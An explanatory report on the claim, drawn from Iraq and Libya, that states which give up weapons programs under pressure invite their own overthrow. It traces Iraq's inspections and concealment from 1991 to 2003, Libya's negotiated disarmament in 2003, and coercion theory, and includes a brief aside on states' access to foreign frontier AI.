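# Lessons States Drew from Iraq and Libya about Giving Up Weapons Programs under Pressure

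## What the lesson says and the terms needed to judge it

The Iraq and Libya lesson is the claim that a government which gives up strategic weapons under pressure makes its own overthrow more likely. It refers to Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who abandoned programs to build weapons of mass destruction (WMD, meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) and were later overthrown and killed. North Korea has made this claim more forcefully than any other government. In January 2016, days after the country's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency KCNA wrote that the two regimes "could not escape the fate of destruction" once they had given up their nuclear programs, according to Naharnet's *N. Korea Cites Kadhafi's 'Destruction' in Nuke Test Defense*.

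The main dates are these:

- 1991: Iraq, defeated in the Gulf War, destroys its banned weapons, much of them in secret.
- 2003: A US-led coalition invades Iraq in March and removes Saddam. In December Libya announces that it will dismantle its weapons programs.
- 2006: North Korea tests its first nuclear device.
- 2011: Libyan rebels, with NATO aircraft supporting them, overthrow and kill Gaddafi.
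- 2018: President Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, meet in Singapore to discuss North Korea's nuclear arsenal.
- 2026: The United States and Israel go to war with Iran, and Kim presents events as proof that North Korea was right to keep its bombs.

Kim made that last point in a March speech to parliament. CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision* noted that he never mentioned Iran by name, but his meaning was plain enough. *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that in the same speech Kim again refused to disarm in exchange for security guarantees.

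Set out as an argument, the lesson has four premises:

1. Iraq and Libya gave up their weapons under pressure.
2. Outside powers then overthrew their governments.
3. Keeping or finishing the weapons would have prevented this.
4. Other threatened governments are in a similar position.

The conclusion is that such governments should keep their weapons. Later sections test each premise against the cases.

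The dates help show whether Iraq and Libya disarmed and whether outsiders then brought down their governments. They cannot settle whether weapons would have prevented this, because nobody can observe what would have happened if either country had continued its weapons program. The order of events is weak evidence on that question. In March 2011, while Western jets were bombing Libya, 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* described the story as Pyongyang would probably see it. The first example was the Soviet Union, which fell apart after Mikhail Gorbachev ended the arms race. But the Soviet Union still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads when it dissolved.

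Observers can also dispute how closely other governments resemble Iraq and Libya. In November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, distinguished even between North Korea and Iran. He said Kim Jong Un wants nuclear weapons to preserve his regime, not to expand its territory (Jooheon Kim 2026, *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival*).

### Coercion, assurance and regime change

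Coercion means using threats or penalties to make a state do something, such as disarm. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) divides every coercive threat into a demand, a punishment, and an assurance that the target will not be punished if it complies. The assurance is easy to overlook because the coercer rarely has to state it, but "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

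Coercion fails more often than the strength of the countries that try it would suggest. The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives three estimates of the success rate of US threats, 18, 29 and 31 percent. Pauly argues that many targets believe the threat but refuse because they expect to suffer even if they comply. The more common explanation is that targets think the threat is a bluff or that they can bear the pain.

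A security assurance is a promise not to attack or overthrow a state. A security guarantee is stronger, because it promises to defend the state. Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new cold war* describes a guarantee as a commitment, like the one NATO allies have, to use US military force on a state's behalf. Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, received only assurances, in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, the Russian and Ukrainian texts used words that translate as "guarantees," but US officials had already stated for the record that those words carried only the weaker sense of the English "assurances." A state that disarms in return for an assurance has to rely on the good faith of the country it fears, whereas a guarantee would replace its weapons with another country's.

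Regime change is the removal of a government by outside force or with decisive outside help. Killing leaders does not by itself count as regime change. In the 2026 war, the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, and many senior figures died, but the structure of government survived, as Bennett (2026) pointed out in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*. Libya in 2011 is harder to classify because Libyans did most of the fighting on the ground. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, describes an overthrow by insurgents with direct US and NATO support. Whether that was regime change depends on whether the insurgents would have lost without that support.

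### Why promises to a disarmed state are hard to believe

Suppose a weak state has a weapon that could do ruinous harm to any invader, and a strong state promises not to attack if the weak state gives it up. The promise may be sincere, but once the weapon is gone, invading is much less dangerous for the strong state, and the weak state has no good way to punish a broken promise. The strong state may also have a new leader by then, one who never promised anything. It therefore has less reason to keep the promise than it had when it made it. The weak state can foresee this and may refuse a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

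Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the one who makes it will later be able to break it and may want to. One of Pauly's examples is Czechoslovakia, which ceded the Sudetenland and its border fortifications there to Germany in 1938. German troops entered Prague the following March.

The commitment problem comes from what the target loses by giving in, while the assurance dilemma, Pauly's own contribution, comes from what the coercer does beforehand. Actions that make a coercer's threat more believable tend to make its promise to stop less believable. Troops massed on a border show resolve, but they look much the same whether their government is bargaining or preparing to invade. A stronger coercer can threaten more convincingly, but its strength also means that less restrains it from hurting the target after the target gives in. If the coercer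 sends the troops home to prove its good faith, it may look as though it never meant the threat.

A rough calculation shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a government puts the chance of invasion at 60 percent if it keeps its weapons program and 10 percent if it surrenders the program. Surrender would then make it much safer. If it instead thinks invasion 55 percent likely after surrender, giving up the program would make it only slightly safer. Harsher threats will not help if they raise both figures together. Pauly does not expect the danger after surrender to be zero, since every concession carries some risk, and a government facing a severe enough punishment will accept a high risk. The Iraq and Libya lesson goes further than the assurance dilemma. According to the lesson, surrender *raises* the chance of overthrow, so a government would be wrong to disarm even if it fully believed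 the threat.

A coercer's assurance can fail even when it is sincere. Often the coercer has several grievances against the same state and uses the same penalties for all of them, so conceding on one brings no relief. Pauly cites a September 2023 exchange in which Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue. Before Iran could use the money, Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

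Coercers can also lose control of their allies. In 1757 a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry to a French general on agreed terms, but France's Native allies, who had come for plunder and had no say in the terms, attacked the British column as it left. A confession can also leave the target worse off if it reveals weapons work the coercer had not known about and convinces the coercer that the target is still hiding something.

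Pauly suggests that a coercer can avoid these failures by attaching separate penalties to separate demands, excluding partners with further demands from the talks, and showing the target how much the coercer already knows. Pauly argues that fear of invasion alone had not persuaded Libya, and credits these steps with its agreement in December 2003.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that whether a target believes an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. If they are right, an overthrow that follows disarmament makes the coercer's later assurances harder to believe, including those a different president offers to a different country.

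No assurance can persuade a government to accept a demand for its own removal, because it would lose everything by complying. As Pauly writes, "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly's chapter on Libya, applies this point to the years from 1986 to 1998, when Washington's main aim was to remove Gaddafi from power.

North Korea's version of the lesson depends on the same idea. The 2016 KCNA commentary argued that Saddam and Gaddafi had erred by yielding to a United States bent on regime change, as Inquirer's *N. Korea cites Kadhafi's 'destruction' in nuke test defense* reported. If Washington wanted the two men gone regardless, disarming could never have protected them. If it would have settled for disarmament, the problem was the assurances, and a better-designed bargain might hold. Much of the disagreement over the cases is about which of these was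 true, and when.

### Programs, weapons and latency

Neither Iraq nor Libya ever had a nuclear bomb, so the phrase "gave up their weapons" needs care. Iraq had come close to being able to build one. Libya had bought centrifuges and warhead designs on the black market but was short of people who could use them. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whom Pauly quotes, thinks the Libyan project was closer to "a plan" than to a program. Pauly disagrees because Libya spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and its leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a weapon.

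Both countries did have chemical weapons. Iraq had used them in the 1980s, against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens. But the term "WMD" covers both chemical and nuclear weapons, which deter very differently. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting during a gas attack, and the effect of the gas depends heavily on the weather. Iraq's chemical stockpile did not keep a US-led coalition from attacking the country in January 1991.

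A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city in minutes. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, gives estimates for Houston of 83,800 dead from a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima and 355,890 from the largest bomb in the current US arsenal. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, when it could reasonably assume that Britain would not use the bomb over them. The threat to use nuclear weapons is most believable when a government's survival is at stake, which is the situation the lesson is about.

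Nuclear latency falls between having no program and having a bomb. Volpe (2023) defines it as "the technical capacity to build the bomb." A latent state could make a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. Some governments have tried to deter attack with this capacity alone. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if attacked, and that whether this happened depended least of all on Yugoslavia. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann finds that latency strengthens deterrence but also triggers conflict and arms races.

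That finding complicates the claim that weapons would have saved Saddam and Gaddafi. A finished bomb might well have deterred an invasion, but neither man ever had more than a half-built program, which might have brought one on sooner. North Korea, by contrast, has probably assembled dozens of warheads, so disarming would mean giving up something that Iraq and Libya never possessed.

The question now arises for AI partly because a US licensing order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the withdrawal as proof that states relying on foreign frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) can lose it within days. States that respond by building their own systems may then face pressure to limit those systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, proposes combining agreements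 on dangerous AI capabilities with a standing threat of sabotage.

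## Iraq, 1991–2003: disarmed, not believed, and invaded

Iraq had lost much of its nuclear program before anyone ordered it to disarm. It had worked on a bomb in secret since Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981. After Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his son-in-law Hussein Kamel ordered a crash effort to build one within six months. The US-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991 also bombed its nuclear sites. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly's chapter on Iraq, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, who have both studied the program closely, think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, Iraq still had a wrecked nuclear program to give up, along with chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to carry them.

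The record of what followed is unusually good for a dictatorship. Saddam taped many of his meetings, and coalition forces captured the tapes in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that looked for the weapons after the invasion, also questioned Saddam and his senior aides at length.

### The 1991 bargain and the secret destruction

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of any missile with a range above 150 kilometers. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for that job and put the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in charge of ending the nuclear program. In return, the Council offered the prospect of lifting the sanctions it had imposed over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq bore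 the burden of proof. It had to declare everything it had, the inspectors had to check the declarations, and the Council would then decide whether to lift the sanctions.

Saddam's government thought it could get through the inspections quickly. On Kamel's advice, it declared only what it believed the UN already knew about, which included some of its missiles and chemical weapons but none of its nuclear or biological weapons work. The inspectors were far more thorough than it expected. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, so that the false declarations would become true. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction and got rid of many papers that could have shown what it once owned. At Rashdiya, where Iraqi scientists had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the laboratory, removed the topsoil and built a replica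 with no detectable trace of enriched uranium.

The secret destruction itself breached the resolution, which called for outside supervision. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's science adviser, later told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision had harmed Iraq about as much as the invasion of Kuwait had.

Saddam felt cheated almost at once. In a meeting taped in August 1991, he complained that he had handed over his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread." He was exaggerating how much he had given up. According to the survey group's key findings, Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, a plant in its biological weapons program, between 1992 and 1994, and dropped that program only in late 1995. The usual statement that Iraq disarmed in 1991 is therefore right for the chemical stockpile and the nuclear program but not for the biological program, where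 Iraq destroyed the weapons and kept the means of making more.

For the next few years Iraq made concessions and waited for sanctions relief. In November 1993, after refusing for two years, it accepted long-term monitoring and hoped that sanctions would end immediately. France and Russia wanted to ease them gradually as Iraq complied. The United States and Britain, which could each veto any change, insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait to force a decision on sanctions, then backed down.

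### Kamel's defection

In August 1995 Kamel, who had fallen out with Saddam's son Uday, fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and US intelligence. A month earlier, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Kamel disclosed that it had made biological warheads for its missiles, and he described the crash program to build a nuclear bomb.

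Saddam's officials hurried to confess before the inspectors could confront them. The security services had been hiding truckloads of documents. Soldiers had burned about a quarter of these when someone thought of blaming Kamel for hiding them. They drove the rest to Kamel's chicken farm by night, and the government invited the inspectors to find them there. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had just thrown dirt over them.

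The CIA concluded after the war that the handover, though staged, was a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment ended in 1995. But at the time it made matters worse for Iraq, because UNSCOM now knew that Iraq's leaders had ordered four years of deception. UNSCOM began to search for documents as well as weapons, and for the people who had hidden them, which led it to Saddam's security services and eventually his palaces. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi leaders concluded that cooperation brought more scrutiny and longer sanctions.

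### Regime change becomes US policy

Meanwhile, Washington was making clear that compliance would not be enough. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and she called for a change of government. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official US policy. This did not yet mean an invasion, and a 2001 State Department memo published by the National Security Archive describes the Clinton administration's policy as money, weapons and propaganda support for Iraqi opposition groups.

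The tapes show that Saddam's advisers knew of the American statements and suspected that no amount of compliance would satisfy the United States. Saddam told them that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. It agreed to resume in November under threat of air strikes, but the inspectors complained of continued obstruction. They left in mid-December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

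Pauly treats this as coercion that failed because it came without an assurance. The argument is persuasive, but the timing does not fully fit. Iraq broke off cooperation two months before Congress passed the act, so the act cannot have caused the break, though Albright's speeches may have contributed. Two discoveries that summer also soured relations. Laboratory tests had found traces linked to the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, which Iraq said it had never filled with chemical agents, and the result leaked in June. French and Swiss tests were later inconclusive. In July, inspectors found an air force document that cast doubt on Iraq's account of its chemical bombs. Al-Sa'adi said the VX affair finally convinced Iraqi officials that UNSCOM was out to get them.

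Sanctions were also becoming easier for Iraq to bear. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, revenue rose from $4.2 billion in 1997 to $17.87 billion in 2000, and smuggling brought in more. The survey group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq had nearly escaped sanctions in practice without meeting their terms. Saddam may have given up on earning relief partly because he expected to get it anyway.

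### The inspectors return and the invasion follows

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration demanded that Iraq disarm and began to move troops toward it. Bush seems to have settled on war early. In March 2002 he told a group of senators that "we're taking him out," and in July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told a colleague that the president had already made up his mind.

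On 8 November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, finding Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and demanding immediate access to any site. Iraq let inspectors back in, now from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving on 18 March 2003. Saddam told his commanders to cooperate completely, and his government dropped its objections to surveillance flights and private interviews with scientists. On 1 March it began destroying its Al Samud II missiles on UNMOVIC's orders because they flew about 30 kilometers farther than allowed. But Iraq's written declaration in December had mostly repeated old information.

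This did not stop the war. The Pentagon warned that troops could not stay ready in the desert through the summer, and Rice argued that the United States had to follow through on its threat. In March Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but said in private that US forces would go in even if he left. An Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors had already told Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, that the war was "a done deal."

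### What the Iraq Survey Group found

In the autumn of 2004, the survey group published its main report, usually called the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, the CIA adviser who directed the work. The group's analysts had searched suspected sites, translated captured documents and interviewed detainees, some of whom also wrote long answers to the analysts' questions as "homework." Saddam had his own debriefer, who knew what the group wanted to find out.

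The main findings were these:

- **Nuclear:** Saddam ended the program in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart it, and the scientists' expertise decayed.
- **Chemical:** Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there was no credible sign that it made more. By 2003 it could probably have produced mustard agent in quantity within three to six months.
- **Biological:** Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992. It could have started a basic new program within weeks or months, but the group saw no sign that it was doing so.

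The group also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. The evidence for this is thinner, because there was no written plan and the finding rests largely on what aides had heard Saddam say or had inferred. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz expected Saddam to restart the nuclear program first but admitted that Saddam had never formally said so. The minister for military industry recalled Saddam telling officials that Iraq would not resume its old programs if the Security Council kept its promise to work for a Middle East free of WMD. Many of these witnesses were facing prosecution and had good reason to shift responsibility to others.

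Bush used the finding to defend the war, saying that Saddam had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to make WMD. Kerr (2004), in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, replied that Saddam lacked the capability to act on his intentions in some fields, and had some capability but no evident intention in others. David Kay, who ran the search before Duelfer, thought that continued UN monitoring would have detected a restarted nuclear program, though it might have missed small-scale chemical or biological cheating.

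Saddam himself had believed something close to the lesson that states later drew from Iraq and Libya. He thought that chemical weapons had saved him from defeat by Iran in the 1980s and that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He gave them up anyway because he wanted sanctions lifted and feared another attack if he refused.

### The problem of proving a negative

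Iraq could not show inspectors weapons that no longer existed, so UNSCOM relied on accounting. It worked out how many weapons Iraq had made or imported, subtracted those Iraq had used in war and those it could show it had destroyed, and treated the rest as possibly still hidden. Because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, UNSCOM could not subtract them. In November 1995, Aziz told Saddam that the UN had established that Iraq made 200 biological bombs, "and we must prove that they have been destroyed."

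The survey group had the same trouble, even though it had advantages the UN had lacked, with the country under occupation and the program's staff available for questioning. Iraq had by then declared 157 biological bombs. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them, but it found no other remnants at the destruction site and could not determine what had happened to the remaining 25.

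Some records survived, but Iraq had other reasons for hiding them. The air force document listed chemical munitions that Iraq had used in its war with Iran, so it would have helped inspectors account for Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraqi officials snatched it from the chief inspector's hands and kept it until 2003 because they feared that Iran would use it to claim reparations. Iraq also hid proof that it had destroyed missile propellant, because the same papers would have shown that it had once made its own oxidizer.

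Inspectors had a fuller account of Iraq's nuclear program. The IAEA concluded in 1999 that it had seen no indication that Iraq had nuclear weapons or any practical capability to make the material for them. But the agency could not verify some of the destruction that Iraq claimed to have done on its own, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Later searches could not make up for the missing records, because after 1995 a search that found nothing was only weak evidence that Iraq had no weapons. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and that inspectors would find hidden weapons 90 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the official should lower the estimate that Iraq is hiding weapons to about 29 percent. But if the official has learned that Iraq is very good at hiding things, and now thinks inspectors would succeed only 30 percent of the time,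 the same result should lower the estimate only to about 74 percent. Western analysts came to reason in the second way because of the chicken farm documents. In a 2006 review, the CIA faulted its analysts for never looking at Iraq's behavior "through an Iraqi prism" (National Security Archive, 2012).

By late 2002 even members of Saddam's cabinet were unsure whether he had hidden weapons. His minister for military industry began to wonder because Bush spoke with such certainty.

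### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

The lost records explain why Iraq could not fully prove its case, but not why it also blocked inspectors, argued over access and kept lying about small things. Scholars have offered several explanations for this behavior.

The best-known explanation is "deterrence by doubt," the idea that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. The main evidence is what Saddam told FBI agents in 2004, in 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations (National Security Archive, 2009). In one of the casual conversations, he said he had kept inspectors out mainly because of the threat from Iran, and that he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States might do (agent's notes, quoted in The Irish Times, *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*).

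According to an account in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam knew he had no weapons and felt that the United States must know it too. If he really believed that, keeping Iran guessing was less reckless than it may sound, because he would have seen little risk in it. He had also let his own generals think he had something in reserve, and their morale dropped when he told them the truth in December 2002.

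Still, the explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. Saddam was explaining his refusal to readmit inspectors, and his explanation does not account for the secret destruction in 1991 or the lies before 1995. Pauly finds no new support for it in the Iraqi records, which show officials worrying about how the United States and the Security Council would react to each admission. According to the survey group, Iran was the main reason Saddam wanted such weapons in future, which may explain much of the theory's appeal.

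Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological and chemical weapons, argues that in the late 1990s Saddam was protecting himself rather than any weapons. The organizations that had hidden the weapons, chiefly the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, also kept Saddam alive. By investigating how they concealed things, UNSCOM was also learning where he slept, who guarded him and how he moved around. The Iraq Survey Group collected much evidence consistent with this account. Saddam was convinced that inspectors could pinpoint his position for US bombers, and according to one former official, he barred them from a party headquarters in late 1998 for that reason. Security officers had orders to hide anything about his family, along with staff lists and files on prisoners. His fear had some basis, since UN inspectors had worked closely with US intelligence during the 1990s.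 Koblentz's account is probably the best available for the standoffs of 1996 to 1998, but it explains less about 1991, when Iraq was actually hiding weapons.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, which covers the whole period, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that a state that has cheated must decide how much to admit. Further denial keeps sanctions in place, but so do further admissions, because each one proves that earlier declarations were false. Harrer gives a small example in a passage reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020). If Iraq had admitted to having a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would have asked what else it had left out. Events after Kamel's defection strongly support this view, since Iraq made its largest disclosure and got its most intrusive inspections in return.

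Braut-Hegghammer (2023) later argued in a seminar that Saddam found it much harder to get subordinates to cooperate in 2002 and 2003 than outsiders realized. Conflicting signals from the top would have made it difficult for officials to know what "full cooperation" meant. From 1996 the government threatened scientists with execution if they kept weapons documents at home. In 1998 a court sent an air force brigadier to prison for failing to hide a document before inspectors reached it.

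Pauly accepts most of this but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In Pauly's account, Iraq held back admissions because it expected to be punished for them, and the United States did punish them with more suspicion. If so, a credible promise that confession would bring relief might have eased the dilemma. The explanations are compatible, and each probably describes part of what happened, but Braut-Hegghammer's explains the most, and Koblentz's helps explain the years when Iraq had least to hide.

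### Three lessons from the same case

People who cite Iraq tend to conflate three different claims. The first is that disarming does not save a government. This is literally true, since Iraq had disarmed and the coalition invaded anyway. But the Bush administration had insisted for months that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, so the case does not show how the United States would have treated a country it *knew* had disarmed. It does suggest that a reputation for having such weapons is poor protection against invasion.

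Another claim is that a government dooms itself by failing to prove it has disarmed. This assumes that the United States mainly wanted the weapons gone. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, calls those who hold this view the "security school." They argue that the Bush administration acted chiefly out of fear of Iraqi WMD and of Iraq's supposed links to terrorists. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes a similar case, with a suspected nuclear program as the main worry. If they are right, Saddam's worst mistake was destroying the weapons without witnesses. Supervised destruction in 1991 might not have ended sanctions, because a hostile Congress would have fought any large concession, but it would have deprived the Bush administration of its main public argument for war.

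The last claim is that nothing saves a government once the other side wants it gone. Those whom Stieb places in the "hegemony school" think the United States went to war to preserve and extend its dominance. If so, better records would have helped Saddam very little. Albright's speech, the 1998 act and Bush's remarks in 2002 all support this claim, as does an ultimatum that demanded Saddam's departure rather than his weapons. This claim is the most discouraging one for anyone who hopes to negotiate disarmament, and North Korea came close to making it when commenting on the war in 2003.

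A declared goal of regime change does not necessarily end compliance, though. Iraq cooperated more in the winter of 2002–03 than at almost any time before, even though Washington plainly wanted to remove Saddam. Pauly concedes that the assurance dilemma does not explain this. Part of the reason may be that Saddam was no longer trying to satisfy Washington. He hoped that if the inspectors found nothing, other members of the Security Council would restrain the Americans and lift the sanctions. The declared goal did more damage to Iraqis' trust in the inspections than to their compliance. After the war, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former US inspector asked about the old gaps in the accounts, because they had assumed that the questions were only ever a pretext.

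While Saddam was still in power, a Washington Institute proposal suggested telling him explicitly that, if he complied, the United States would tolerate his regime as long as he attacked no one. The Bush administration instead relied on threats alone, so we don't know how he would have responded to such a promise.

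## Libya, 1999–2004: what was given up and what was promised

Libya disarmed very differently from Iraq. It negotiated on and off for more than four years, then let American, British and international experts take its equipment away. By the end of 2004, American officials knew fairly well what Libya had owned and surrendered. They never knew this about Iraq before the invasion.

### From Lockerbie to the secret talks

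In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. Libya had already approached Washington through former US officials, including former senator Gary Hart. The State Department told Hart that it would discuss nothing until Libya handed over the suspects.

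Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* describes how international support for the sanctions was crumbling by 1998. That August the United States and Britain proposed trying the two suspects before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. The Security Council would suspend UN sanctions once the suspects arrived, but US sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programs. Gaddafi suspected that the trial might be used to attack his government. He handed over the two men in April 1999, after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, passed on an assurance that the trial would not "undermine the Libyan regime."

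Secret talks between the three countries began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered to end its WMD programs at the first session. The Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first. Their intelligence agencies saw no urgent threat from Libyan weapons, and the victims' families opposed any improvement in relations before a settlement. The Americans suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential election.

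Meanwhile Libya was buying nuclear equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold the technology on the black market. In September 2000 Libya received two advanced centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium a bomb needs. It then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly describes a "dual-track approach" going back to the 1990s, in which Gaddafi looked for a deal but kept working on a bomb in case he didn't get one.

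Talks resumed in October 2001, and in August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion.

### The negotiations of 2003

In the autumn of 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Gaddafi proposing talks on Libya's weapons. Libya approached MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Pauly says Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam made the approach, while Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, say it was Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence.

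Three meetings between April and August achieved little. In September Gaddafi received Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 in an office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He told them he wanted to "clean the file," but angrily denied having any WMD when Kappes asked about them.

By then American and British spies had penetrated Khan's network and knew that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In early October they intercepted it at the Italian port of Taranto, took off five containers labeled "used machine parts," and let the ship sail on. John Bolton, a hard-line State Department official who knew nothing about the talks, planned a press conference to announce the seizure, but the White House kept it secret and sent Allen and Kappes to show Kusa the evidence.

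Within two weeks a team of experts was in Libya. The Libyans talked about missiles and chemical weapons but insisted that the nuclear work was for electricity. On 20 November, in England, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing the purchases with Matuq M. Matuq, who ran the Libyan nuclear program. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over the weapon design.

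Two days after that visit ended, the world saw pictures of Saddam Hussein in American custody. Gaddafi then suggested postponing the announcement and wanted assurance that he would not be next. Blair spoke with him by telephone for half an hour. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country had decided "with its own free will" to get rid of its banned weapons.

### What Libya handed over

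The United States began flying out the most sensitive material in January 2004. In all, foreign officials removed about 55,000 pounds of documents and components, and by September everything Libya had bought from Khan was gone.

The nuclear entries in the table below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's final accounting of the program. The chemical entries draw on OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that states destroy their stocks, and on the Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*. The missile numbers are those of Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*

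| Item | What Libya had | What it lacked, or what happened next |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges (older design) | 20 assembled, and parts for 200 more | Libya had begun linking 92 machines into three groups but finished none |
| L-2 centrifuges (advanced design) | 2 delivered, 10,000 ordered | Other parts arrived in bulk from December 2002, but no rotating parts |
| Uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) | About 2 tonnes | Libya had no means of making more |
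| Uranium concentrate | 2,263 tonnes, imported from Niger | Libya could not turn it into gas |
| Nuclear weapon design | Documents on design and manufacture | Inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked from them |
| Chemical weapons | Nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,390 tonnes of ingredients and 3,563 empty bombs | Libya crushed the bombs in 2004 but did not start destroying the mustard agent until 2010 |
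| Missiles | 5 Scud-Cs (range 800 km) and hundreds of Scud-Bs (300 km) | Libya sent the Scud-Cs to the United States and promised to modify the Scud-Bs |

Inspectors found no substantial biological weapons program.

Libya's 2004 chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. After Gaddafi fell, the new government reported shells and bombs filled with mustard agent that his officials had left out. These munitions held 1.6 tonnes of the agent, about 6 percent of Libya's total, according to OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013).

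Libya had not destroyed everything it did declare, either. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* reports that it had eliminated about 13.5 tonnes of mustard agent when a heating unit at the disposal plant broke down in February 2011. Roughly 11 declared tonnes remained. So when the uprising began that month, Gaddafi had given up his nuclear program but still had part of his chemical arsenal.

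### How far Libya was from a bomb

In March 2004 US officials displayed the captured equipment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and spoke of 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, objected that these were only casings. He doubted that more than two had rotors, the hardest part to make. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor.

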